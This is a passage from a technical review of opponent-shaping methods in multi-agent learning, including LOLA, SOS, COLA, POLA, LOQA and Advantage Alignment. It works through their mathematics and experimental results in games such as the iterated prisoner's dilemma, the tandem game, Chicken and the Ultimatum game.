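### Why influence leads to reciprocity

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma ignore the past, LOLA doesn't help either. The co-player's payoff then falls by 1 for each unit increase in its own cooperation, whatever the agent does, so LOLA's extra term is zero.

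This changes once the agent can react. Suppose, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis, that the agent cooperates with probability q after a defection and q + r after a cooperative move, and that the learner cooperates in a share x of rounds. With the payoffs of the first table, and ignoring discounting, the two returns are

V₁ = 2x − (q + rx) − 2 and V₂ = 2(q + rx) − x − 2

A naive agent would lower both q and r, because either kind of cooperation costs it something now. A LOLA agent also considers the learner's slope in x, which is 2r − 1. This depends on r but not on q, so only r earns a correction:

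- slope in q: −1
- slope in r: −x + 2η(2 − r)

If the agent starts with no reciprocity (r = 0) against a learner that cooperates half the time, the slope in r is −0.5 + 4η, which is positive when the look-ahead rate η is above 1/8. The agent then reduces its unconditional cooperation and makes more of its cooperation depend on the learner's last move. If it continues in this direction until q is 0 and r is 1, it plays tit-for-tat.

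The agent may also stop short of full reciprocity. Once the learner always cooperates (x = 1), the slope in r turns negative above r = 2 − 1/(2η). With η at 0.4, the agent settles at r = 0.75 and repays three quarters of the learner's cooperation. This is above the threshold of 1/2, so the learner still does best by cooperating. The learner gets −1.5 a round while the agent gets −0.75, which is extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. Nothing in the formula favors an even split, so whether it produces one depends on what the co-player will accept.

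### The first experiments

In the 50-run experiment described earlier, the agents could calculate every derivative exactly. Foerster and colleagues also trained 50 pairs of each kind that had to estimate the derivatives from batches of 4,000 sampled games.

| Pair | Tit-for-tat | Average reward per round | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.14 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 0.19 |
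| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 0.34 |

The rewards are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat figures. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated by playing tit-for-tat, the naive average reward would have been about −1.8, so the percentage must include policies that resemble tit-for-tat but don't lead to cooperation. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) repeated the exact version with a stricter test. They counted a run as tit-for-tat only if the pair earned more than 80 per cent of the best joint reward and each agent cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. With well-chosen learning rates, LOLA passed in all 20 runs and naive learning in none. The result is therefore reliable for policies that consist of five separate probabilities, but LOLA often failed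 when they used a neural network instead.

LOLA agents did well against naive learners too. In another experiment with exact derivatives, Foerster and colleagues paired the learning rules in every combination. The table gives the average reward per round of the agent named on the left:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

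An agent earns more with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever rule the co-player uses. The better choice for each player also leads to the best joint result, so the choice between the two rules is not itself a prisoner's dilemma. When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, both do better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent gains 0.72 and the naive learner only 0.46. We would expect this uneven split if the LOLA agent gives back somewhat less than it receives, as in the calculation above, but averages alone cannot establish that. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner, though this did no visible harm in this game.

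LOLA also played a round-robin tournament against four established learning algorithms, with 1,000 episodes per pairing and 200 rounds per episode. Two of the algorithms learned the value of actions, one for its own actions alone and the other for joint actions. The other two adjusted their policies directly, one at a speed that depended on whether it was winning. None of the four takes the exact gradient steps that LOLA assumes, but LOLA still had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma, so a roughly correct model of learning was good enough here. The four algorithms were also not designed to influence their co-players' learning, so the tournament did not test LOLA against another algorithm that does this.

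In matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, LOLA ranked near the middle of the competing algorithms. However, pairs of LOLA agents reliably reached the only equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads half the time, while naive learners with exact gradients never did. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting a predictable co-player would make the agent itself easier to exploit after the co-player's next learning step.

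All these experiments measure rewards and cooperation, and none tests how an agent interprets a defection. LOLA can teach a co-player not to defect, but it has no component for inferring why the co-player defected. It assumes from the start that the co-player is a naive learner, so it never considers whether the co-player has instead turned hostile. The assumption also affects only the updates between episodes. Within an episode the agent plays a fixed policy, and if that policy is tit-for-tat, it answers every defection with a defection, whatever the cause. After a single accidental defection, two such agents would fall into alternating retaliation, like any other pair of tit-for-tat players.

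### What the agent must know

A LOLA agent needs the co-player's payoffs, policy parameters and learning rule, including the learning rate, to calculate the extra term. In the experiments with exact derivatives, it has all of these. The sampled version still uses the co-player's rewards and parameters, but it estimates the second-order term by measuring how the co-player's return varies with both players' combined actions over many games. These estimates are noisy, and OpenAI notes that the method works best with large batches and complete games, which require a lot of memory and computing power.

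Foerster and colleagues relaxed one of the three requirements, access to the co-player's parameters. The agent can instead estimate them by finding the values that make the co-player's observed actions most probable, then use these values in the LOLA rule. Because the co-player keeps changing, the agent repeatedly refits the estimate to the most recent games. Each estimate is in effect a fixed-policy model, and the assumed gradient step turns it into a learner model. The agent doesn't check that step against the changes between successive estimates, so it never revises its view of how the co-player learns.

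They tested this version in the Coin Game, a coin-collecting dilemma like the one Tang and colleagues used. A red and a blue agent each get one point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. Each agent's policy is a neural network with a memory of earlier moves. Over ten training runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and those that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60 per cent of the time.

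The drop from 80 to 60 per cent cuts the agents' joint earnings by two thirds. If a share f of the coins goes to the agent of the matching colour, the two agents together earn 2f − 1 points per coin, which is 0.6 with known parameters and 0.2 with estimated ones. Indiscriminate collecting would earn 0 and full cooperation 1.

Even these figures are uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues found errors in the original program that make the results impossible to reproduce. For instance, when both agents reached a coin together, the red one always got it. In the corrected version, LOLA agents soon learned to always defect. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues also used a later form of LOLA, shorter games and a larger network. Still, the original Coin Game result is only weak evidence that LOLA scales beyond simple games.

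Estimating a co-player's parameters raises a further problem that more data cannot solve. Many different sets of parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour, and Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that an agent therefore can't recover the true ones from observed play. But the predicted learning step depends on which set the agent picks. In the helping game, suppose that the co-player sets its help b through a parameter φ, with b = 2φ. A gradient step on φ moves b four times as far as a step of the same rate on b itself, so the LOLA slope becomes −1 + 24η. Two agents can then agree completely about what the co-player is doing now and still respond in opposite ways. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, an agent that assumes the co-player adjusts b directly gets a slope of −0.4 and cuts its help, while one that assumes the co-player adjusts φ gets +1.4 and raises it.

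Zhao and colleagues showed that the way a LOLA agent represents its co-player's policy can affect how often it cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. They let the agents learn each other's policies from unlimited data, to rule out noise, and varied only how the model of the co-player stored its five probabilities. Agents using a plain table learned to cooperate with probability 1.00 after mutual cooperation. When the table mixed the same five numbers together in a reversible way, that probability fell to 0.23.

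When the co-player's policy has few parameters and the agent represents them in a suitable form, the version of LOLA that estimates those parameters has performed well. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) entered it in a tournament with several newer shaping methods. The LOLA agent received both players' payoffs, fitted the co-player's policy to its observed actions and assumed a naive update. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds, and the agents could learn after each match. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA came second of nine, behind only the paper's new method and ahead of rivals that had trained extensively beforehand. In matching pennies, it came sixth of seven. Unlike the 2018 tournament, this one included co-players that were trying to shape LOLA.

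LOLA still had to be given the co-player's payoffs and assume its learning rule. In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI listed inferring rewards from observed learning as future work. According to Lee and colleagues, later methods dropped different LOLA requirements: M-FOS (2022) shapes its co-player without a model of the learning rule, though it still sees the co-player's policy in simple games, while SHAPER (2024) acts only on its own history of play.

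## What goes wrong when each player takes the other for a naive learner?

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. This did no visible harm in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but in some other games both players end up worse off than two naive learners would.

### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues constructed a game to show the problem. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, where negative numbers mean pedalling backwards. The riders do badly if their forces don't cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to keep low, are

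L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Let s = x + y. The slope of L₁ in x and the slope of L₂ in y are both 2s − 2, so naive learners stop changing when s = 1. The points where s = 1 are the game's stable points, and naive learners with a small learning rate return to them after a disturbance. At the stable point where the riders push equally hard, each has a loss of 0.

A LOLA rider also considers the other's next step. A naive co-player changes y by −α(2s − 2), where α is both its learning rate and the rider's look-ahead rate. For each unit that the rider adds to x, the co-player's step therefore falls by 2α. Each unit less of y is worth 2s to the rider, so pushing harder seems to earn a bonus of 4αs. Under the original LOLA rule, the slope of the rider's loss becomes

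2s − 2 − 4αs

This is zero at s = 1/(1 − 2α). With α = 0.1, two LOLA riders settle at s = 1.25, and if they push equally hard, each has a loss of 1.25² − 1.25 = 0.3125 instead of 0. Both would gain by pushing less hard, but for each the imagined bonus exactly cancels that gain.

The same reasoning works well against a rider who really is naive. With α at 0.1, the total settles at about 1.11. After that, the LOLA rider adds 0.022 to its force at every update, the naive rider reduces its force by the same amount, and the LOLA rider's loss falls without limit.

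Letcher and colleagues call the behaviour of two LOLA riders "arrogant", because each accelerates to make the other comply and doesn't adapt to the other's attempt to do the same. Either rider could take the other's refusal to give way for hostility, although it comes from a mistake they both make. Letcher and colleagues' own version of LOLA keeps the correction for the co-player's next policy that Foerster and colleagues dropped. In this version, the riders stop at s = 4/3 with an average loss of 4/9. A smaller learning rate reduces the damage but also slows learning.

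### Limiting the influence term

LookAhead, which forecasts the co-player's step without trying to influence it, does stop at the stable points. Letcher and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS). An SOS agent takes the LookAhead step and adds LOLA's influence term multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1. With p = 0 it behaves like LookAhead, and with p = 1 like LOLA. Two rules limit p at every update:

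- If the influence term works against the LookAhead step, p must be small enough that it cancels no more than a set fraction of that step.
- If the players' naive gradients are close to zero, p can be no larger than the square of their combined length, so influence fades out near points where naive learners would stop.

If SOS starts at s = 4/3, where the LOLA riders got stuck, LookAhead pushes each rider to ease off, with a slope of 0.53, and the influence term pushes back just as strongly. With the set fraction at one half, p becomes 0.5 and half of the LookAhead step remains, so the riders ease off. SOS reached the stable points in all 300 runs, with an average loss of 0. It also learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma about as reliably as LOLA did. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable point whenever it starts close to one, provided the learning rate is small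 enough and some technical conditions hold.

But an SOS agent still assumes that its co-player is naive. It gives this assumption less weight only when acting on it would stop the pair from converging. It also needs both players' gradients to calculate p.

### "I model you modelling me"

A more direct remedy is to model the co-player as a LOLA agent, which Foerster and colleagues call second-order LOLA. A third-order agent would assume a second-order co-player, and so on. But two agents of the same order still model each other incorrectly, because each assumes the other is one order lower than it is.

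Foerster and colleagues tried second-order LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact derivatives. The table gives average rewards per round:

| Pair | Reward of the agent named first | Reward of its co-player |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA against LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA against LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |
| LOLA against a naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Second-order LOLA against a naive learner | −1.46 | −1.46 |

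Against a LOLA agent, the second-order agent models its co-player's learning rule correctly, yet it earned less than an ordinary LOLA agent, which models that rule incorrectly. Correctly predicting one learning step evidently doesn't guarantee a better result after many steps. Against a naive learner, the second-order agent mistakes its co-player for a LOLA agent, and it again earned less than LOLA. Foerster and colleagues took these results as a sign that LOLA would not lead to an arms race of ever higher-order agents. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one game and one step size, and they did not report how two second-order agents fare against each other.

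In the tandem game, higher orders can make matters much worse. *COLA* counts naive learning as order 0 and LOLA as order 1, and calculates the effect of the co-player's step exactly instead of using a straight-line approximation. If hₙ is the step that a rider of order n takes, then

hₙ₊₁ = −α · ∂/∂x [(s + hₙ)² − 2x]

and with α = 1 this gives

hₙ = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s)

At the stable point s = 1, naive riders stay where they are. LOLA riders each add 4 to their force, second-order riders add 12, third-order riders 28 and fourth-order riders 60. The steps grow with each order because a naive rider with such a high learning rate overreacts, cutting its force by 2 for every unit the other adds. Each rider so expects the total to fall when it pushes harder, and the harder it expects the other to push, the more it pushes to prevent this.

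In this game, the steps of the recursion approach a limit when the rate α is below 3/8. At α = 0.5 they alternate forever, with odd orders adding 1 and even orders subtracting s.

### Looking for mutually consistent updates

If the recursion does approach a limit, two agents at that limit predict each other's steps correctly. *COLA* turns this property into a definition. Let f₁ and f₂ be update functions, which give each player's step for every possible pair of policies. They are consistent if

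f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α · ∂/∂θ₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α · ∂/∂θ₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)

Each player follows the gradient of its own loss, evaluated after the step the other will actually take rather than the step a naive learner would take.

The method in the paper, Consistent LOLA or COLA, searches for such functions directly instead of climbing through the orders. Two neural networks represent f₁ and f₂. For any pair of policies, the consistency loss measures how far the two sides of the first equation are apart:

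C₁ = ‖f₁ + α · ∂/∂θ₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)‖

C₂ does the same for the second equation. The program draws random pairs of policies, computes C₁ + C₂ and adjusts the networks to reduce it. Once this sum stops falling, the trained networks supply both players' learning steps in the actual game. This takes only second-order derivatives, whereas each further order of LOLA requires derivatives one order higher. But COLA still requires full knowledge of both players' losses and parameters.

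The average squared consistency losses in the tandem game show where the recursion fails:

| α | LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.000002 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.66 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 12.35 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 1.0 | 128 | 131,072 | below 10⁻¹² |

COLA was less successful in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. At α = 1 its loss was 1.06, far below the 381 of fourth-order LOLA but not close to zero. The players still earned nearly the best joint payoff by playing a noisy version of tit-for-tat. At α = 0.03 COLA was less consistent than ordinary LOLA, with a loss of 0.16 compared with 0.002, even though it was designed for consistency.

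Consistency does make learning more stable in some games. In the zero-sum game from the previous section, where one player loses xy and the other gains it, *COLA* proves that LOLA and SOS move further and further from the equilibrium when α is above 1. Linear consistent updates reach the equilibrium for any α, and do so faster when α is higher.

*COLA* also shows that competitive gradient descent, a simple formula, gives the limit of higher-order LookAhead, not of higher-order LOLA as earlier claimed. The formula therefore leaves out each player's influence on the co-player, and it leads to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

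### Correct forecasts don't cure arrogance

Researchers had suspected that LOLA leaves stable points because of its false assumption about the co-player. *COLA* disproves this with the tandem game. At α = 1, the players' updates are consistent if both follow

f = −½(s − 2)

To check this, suppose the co-player takes this step. The rider then expects a total of ½(s + 2) and a loss of ¼(s + 2)² − 2x. Following the gradient of that loss gives a step of −½(s + 2) + 2, which equals −½(s − 2), so each rider forecasts the other correctly. Yet if they start at the stable point s = 1, each adds 0.5 to its force, and they come to rest at s = 2. If they push equally hard, this raises each rider's loss from 0 to 2.

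Lower rates reduce the damage but don't remove it. At α = 0.1, the consistent riders that higher-order LOLA approaches stop at s ≈ 1.17 and lose 0.20 each. Under first-order LOLA, by the same exact calculation, they lose 0.41 each, so correcting the false belief removes about half the harm at this rate. The theorem shows that for any α above zero, no linear consistent solution preserves more than one of the tandem game's infinitely many stable points.

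The reason is that a correct forecast doesn't remove the incentive to push. At a stable point, a little extra force barely hurts a rider and makes the co-player's next step smaller. This is still true when the rider knows that the co-player is about to push too. Consistent riders also repeat LOLA's timing error of expecting the other to respond to a force it has not yet seen.

Consistency also doesn't determine which update the co-player uses. At α = 1, the riders are also consistent if both follow f = −2(s + 1), which makes each cut its force by 4 at the stable point. Two agents could therefore both require consistency and still mispredict each other. In practice, separate training runs of COLA found similar solutions in the tandem game and matching pennies.

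### Chicken and the Ultimatum game

Insisting that the other player yield costs far more in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *COLA* used these payoffs, with the agent's first:

| | Co-player swerves | Co-player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

At high look-ahead rates, agents using SOS or LOLA with the straight-line approximation crashed, while those using COLA, higher-order LOLA, competitive gradient descent or LOLA with exact calculation swerved.

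Both versions of LOLA assume a naive co-player, so that assumption can't be the whole reason for the crash. A calculation suggests that the straight-line approximation causes it. Suppose both players go straight with probability 0.5, and each adjusts the log-odds of doing so with learning and look-ahead rates of 0.5. A naive co-player's next step would lower its probability of going straight to 0.002, which would give the agent a payoff of about 0.4. The approximation predicts a payoff of 53, although the most anyone can get in this game is 1. The resulting slope towards going straight is about 66, compared with 0.5 when calculated exactly. A single update then makes both players almost certain to go straight, and the slopes there are too small for either to recover. The limits in SOS don't help at this starting point, because LookAhead uses the same approximation and already points towards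 going straight.

In the Ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to divide 10 dollars, either 5 each or 8 for itself and 2 for the other. The second player always accepts the fair split but can reject the unfair one, which leaves both with nothing. The first player earns more on average by being fair only if the second would accept an unfair offer less than five eighths of the time. A naive second player learns to accept unfair offers, because 2 dollars is better than nothing. To get fair offers, the second player has to keep its chance of rejecting unfair ones above three eighths, even though each rejection costs it 2 dollars.

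At low look-ahead rates, every method in *COLA*'s experiments ended with the unfair split. At a high rate, only COLA consistently reached the fair split. *COLA* counts this as a better outcome, but both splits pay out the full 10 dollars, so the fair split only moves money from the first player to the second.

### Mutual prediction beyond gradient learning

Economists began studying a similar problem in the 1920s, long before LOLA, by analysing firms that hold conjectures about how rivals will react to their choices. In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) study the case in which each player chooses its best action given its conjecture, and each conjecture matches how the other player actually reacts. They give conditions under which a game with quadratic costs has a unique stable equilibrium of this kind, but some quadratic games have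 none. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) reports that even markets with two firms may lack consistent conjectures of a simple mathematical form.

In the tandem game, no pair of linear conjectures about how the other rider will respond can be correct on both sides. Suppose one rider expects the other to offset part of any extra force. Its best response is to hold the total force at a fixed level, which means fully offsetting any change the other makes. If the other rider knows this, it expects no penalty for extra force and has no reason to stop pushing.

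People don't seem to get caught in the regress. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) asked volunteers to move a mouse or finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible, while a machine with a different goal also affected the bar. In one experiment with 20 people, the machine estimated how each person reacted to it, chose the best policy given that estimate, and repeated this as the person adapted. The policies moved towards mutually consistent conjectures, and the machine's estimates matched the theoretical predictions of human behaviour. But as with second-order LOLA, accurate prediction did not lead to a better result for the predictor, and the people benefited at the machine's expense. In another experiment, the machine varied its policy slightly and kept whatever improved its own result, which brought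 it close to its best possible outcome at the people's expense.

Other methods stop the recursion after a few steps. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) builds on a model in which an agent estimates what an observer believes about the agent's hidden role. The agent predicts how its actions will change this belief, but it has to assume that the observer updates by Bayes' rule. Mahadew and Shock's intention-based agents stop even sooner, since each infers what the other meant to do but doesn't represent that the other is making the same inference about it.

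In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) address the full recursion, in which each agent models the other as a learner that is also modeling it. They observe that learning-aware methods often implicitly assume that other agents are not learning-aware. A Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth, even about a co-player that keeps learning, if the agent gave the truth some probability at the start. This condition is hard for two such agents to meet, because adding one agent's best policy to the other's hypotheses changes the other's best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's hypotheses. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues proved that there is a predictor that avoids this problem, because its hypotheses include worlds containing agents that use the same predictor.

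Their agents also predict their own actions, so they can treat those actions as evidence of what a similar agent will do. In the tandem game, a rider that knows its co-player is an exact copy would expect y to equal x. Its loss would then be 4x² − 2x, which is lowest at x = 0.25. Both riders would have a loss of −0.25, better than the 0 they get by pushing equally hard at a stable point. However, the existence proof concerns idealised agents that begin with a probability for every computable world, which no trained system can do.

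## What if the assumed learning speed, horizon or form of policy is wrong?

An agent may correctly model its co-player as a naive learner but get the details wrong. It has to assume how fast the co-player learns, how many learning steps to look ahead, which parameters the co-player adjusts and what the co-player wants. An error in any of these assumptions changes how the agent expects the co-player to behave, and therefore which behavior it might mistake for hostility.

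### Speed

Suppose the agent in the helping game overestimates how fast the co-player learns. It assumes a look-ahead rate of 0.5, but the co-player learns at a rate of 0.05. The returns are V₁ = 3b − a for the agent and V₂ = 2ab − b for the co-player, where a and b are their levels of help. When the agent's help is at 0.9, the slope of the co-player's return with respect to its own help is 2 · 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The agent therefore expects the co-player's help to rise by 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4 at the next update, but it rises by only 0.05 · 0.8 = 0.04.

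The co-player is increasing its help, as the agent hoped, but at a tenth of the expected speed. Suppose the agent considers only two explanations, a willing learner with a rate of 0.5 and a resister that never changes its help. Suppose also that it measures changes in help with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. A measured rise of 0.04, instead of the expected 0.4, is then about 600 times as likely from the resister as from the willing learner. An agent that began 99 per cent sure that its co-player was willing would now be 86 per cent sure that it was a resister. A fixed-policy model would not have created this false expectation, because it predicts no change.

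Adding a slow learner to the hypotheses helps only if the agent waits for more evidence. After one update, the slow learner and the resister fit the evidence almost equally well. If the agent keeps its own help at the same level for ten updates, the co-player's help rises by 0.4 in total, and the slow learner becomes about 3,000 times as likely as the resister.

The assumed rate also determines what a LOLA agent does. The slope of its objective with respect to its own help is −1 + 6η, which is +2 at the assumed rate and −0.7 at the true one. With the correct rate, the agent would have cut its help to a co-player that reciprocates, because LOLA counts only the co-player's next step. One extra unit of help, given for a single update, lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's help by 0.1, which adds 0.3 to the agent's payoff. The co-player keeps up that extra help afterwards,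 so the agent makes up the loss by the fourth update.

If the agent looks M steps ahead instead of one, the slope becomes −1 + 6Mη. Ten steps at the true rate of 0.05 give a slope of +2, the same as one step at 0.5. In this game, the two assumptions lead to the same action, but a small first step contradicts only the assumption of one large step. The false reading arises only in an agent that uses such predictions to judge its co-player, which LOLA doesn't do.

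Experiments confirm that speed affects the outcome. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, *COLA* reports that every method it tested ended in mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. The near-optimal payoffs of COLA agents described earlier came at a rate of 1. However, higher-order LOLA diverged at that rate, and in matching pennies LOLA and SOS mostly failed to settle when the rate was high. These experiments set the assumed rate equal to the actual one, so they do not test the effect of a wrong assumption about speed. They also measure only payoffs, policies and the consistency of the updates, so they cannot show whether a slow learner would be misread.

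### Horizon

LOLA-DiCE, a later version of LOLA, can simulate several consecutive naive steps by the co-player and improve the agent's return after the last one. Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of simulated steps in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients and 64 runs. In their version of the game, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

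Pairs that looked a few steps ahead learned to cooperate, but pairs that looked many steps ahead got low returns. In the pairs that simulated 20 steps, this was because each agent had learned to extort the other. Constant defection would also have explained the low returns, so Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy from the end of 20-step training and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, which it would not have done against an agent that always defected.

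Two extortioners can easily end up defecting against each other. The extortioner described in the first section never cooperates after mutual defection, so if two of them defect in the same round, they defect for the rest of the game. Each could then mistake the other for a player that refuses to cooperate, even though each would cooperate most of the time with a co-player that gave in.

The number of steps matters because the simulation starts from the co-player's current policy. After a few steps, the simulated co-player still resembles the real one, which is also an extortioner, so the agent's best reply is to cooperate. After 20 steps, the simulated co-player has given in to extortion, and the agent chooses a policy suited to that. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs two pressures. An agent moves from defection to extortion because it can influence a learner, and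 then from extortion to cooperation because it meets a co-player that doesn't give in quickly.

They tested this explanation by adding the plain naive gradient, which responds to the co-player's current policy, to LOLA's update. This improved the returns of agents that looked many steps ahead. Besides the long horizon, the experiment included another false assumption, that the co-player was a naive learner, when it was also a LOLA agent. They measured returns, not what either agent inferred about the other.

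An agent can also be wrong about the co-player's initial policy. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained language models to shape naive learners that began with different policies, and the shapers exploited all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers averaged 3.97 points a round, compared with 1 for mutual defection. But the researchers trained a shaper against each of these learners, so the result does not show how well a shaper would do against an initial policy it had not trained against.

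### Form of policy

Two co-players can behave identically and still learn differently. In the earlier example, one co-player sets its help b through a parameter φ, with b = 2φ, so its help changes four times as much at each step as it would if the co-player adjusted b directly. Zhao and colleagues showed that the choice of parameters can also change where learning ends.

Zhao and colleagues took the usual table of five numbers for the prisoner's dilemma and rewrote it so that the number for when the player had cooperated and the other had defected affected all five probabilities of cooperating. Lowering this number by one unit made the player less forgiving in that situation, but raised the log-odds of cooperating in every other situation by two units. The new table could still express every policy that the old one could, yet LOLA agents that used it never learned tit-for-tat. In another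 test, they gave two neural networks different weights that produced the same policy. After a single LOLA update, the networks' policies were very different.

Their remedy, Proximal LOLA (POLA), starts from another way to describe a gradient step. A step at rate η is the change that maximises a straight-line estimate of the return minus a penalty equal to the squared distance moved divided by 2η. Ordinary gradient methods measure this distance in parameters. To raise its help by 0.2, the co-player in the example has to move φ by only 0.1, so it moves further because the penalty is a quarter of what it would be if it adjusted b directly.

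POLA measures the distance between policies instead. Let π₁ and π₂ be the current policies, and let D measure how much a policy's action probabilities change. The agent assumes that the co-player will choose the new policy π₂′ that maximises

V₂(π₁′, π₂′) − w₂ · D(π₂, π₂′)

and itself chooses the π₁′ that maximises

V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − w₁ · D(π₁, π₁′)

where w₁ and w₂ set the strength of the penalties. As in LOLA, the agent takes into account that π₂′ depends on π₁′. Zhao and colleagues proved that if each maximum is unique, two ways of writing down the same policies lead to the same new policies. An agent that has to infer its co-player's policy from observed actions can therefore represent it in any form.

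Finding the exact maximum usually takes too much computation, so the practical versions approximate it with repeated gradient steps. These versions learned tit-for-tat with both tables and neural networks, and kept most of their performance with the rewritten table. Zhao and colleagues also tested recurrent networks that read the whole history of play, in a game where mutual cooperation paid each player 0.33 and mutual defection paid 0. Over ten runs, POLA pairs almost always cooperated, while LOLA pairs often learned to always defect. POLA agents that had to infer each other's policies did about as well in this game and slightly worse in the Coin Game.

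POLA still requires an assumption about learning speed, because the agent has to choose w₂. In the helping game, if D is half the squared change in b, a w₂ of 2 corresponds to a look-ahead rate of 0.5. The agent also still assumes that the co-player isn't trying to shape it. Zhao and colleagues compared policies, updates and rewards, but did not examine how an agent would explain an update it had failed to predict.

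### Modelling the co-player's values instead of its steps

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid simulating the co-player's learning altogether. They assume that it favours actions with a higher action value, written Q, which is the return it can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. The probability that it chooses action b is

e^Q₂(b) / (sum of e^Q₂(b′) over all its possible actions b′)

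The agent can influence these values through its replies. With the payoffs in the first table and no discounting, cooperation is worth 2r − 1 more to the co-player than defection, where r is the agent's degree of reciprocity. Under LOQA's assumption, the co-player therefore cooperates with a probability of 27 per cent when r is 0 and 73 per cent when r is 1.

The difference 2r − 1 is also the slope that a naive learner follows, so both models give the agent a reason to reciprocate. But a naive learner changes gradually, whereas LOQA's imagined co-player responds as soon as the values change. A real co-player has to learn the new values from experience, and until it does, it will behave as if the agent had not changed. An agent that expected an immediate response could mistake this delay for resistance. The predicted response also depends on the scale of the payoffs, and doubling them all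 would raise it from 73 per cent to 88.

LOQA agents learned policies resembling tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, they averaged a reward of 0.3 against each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for POLA. All three LOQA runs passed a strict test of reciprocity on larger grids up to 6 × 6, while POLA and M-FOS failed it on every grid larger than 3 × 3.

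Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA can't shape co-players that choose their actions differently from how it assumes they do. The resulting losses can still be small. A constant defector violates the assumption, but LOQA agents lost only 0.05 a step to it, compared with 0.03 for POLA agents. These tests, like the earlier ones, measured rewards, not interpretations.

### Advantage Alignment

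Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, turn this idea into a small change to standard reinforcement learning. They assume that the co-player learns to maximise its own return and chooses actions in proportion to e^(βQ), where β measures how strongly it favours the better ones. A standard method makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it is worth more than the policy's average in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A₁ in round t with

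A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t)

where S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k. Here A₂ is the co-player's advantage and γ is the discount factor. S is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse.

For example, suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and a cooperative move has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the co-player. If there were only two earlier rounds and the agent's advantage was +1 in both, S is 1.71 and A* is about 1.04, so the agent learns to cooperate more in such situations. If its advantage was −1 in both, A* is about −2.04 and it learns to cooperate less.

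S records how well recent play has gone for the agent, but not why. An accident, a step in the co-player's learning and a deliberate betrayal all lower S equally if they harm the agent equally. Because the formula contains no belief about the cause, it cannot contain a false belief that the co-player betrayed the agent, but it can still train an agent to retaliate for an accident.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's update has nearly the same form as Advantage Alignment's, and that LOLA's has a similar form under a condition on how policies are parameterised. They also proved that Advantage Alignment's extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so the method avoids LOLA's problem of pushing players away from an equilibrium. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the method has to steer players elsewhere before they reach it. It did so in the prisoner's dilemma, where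 agents with recurrent networks learned something close to tit-for-tat in games of 16 rounds.

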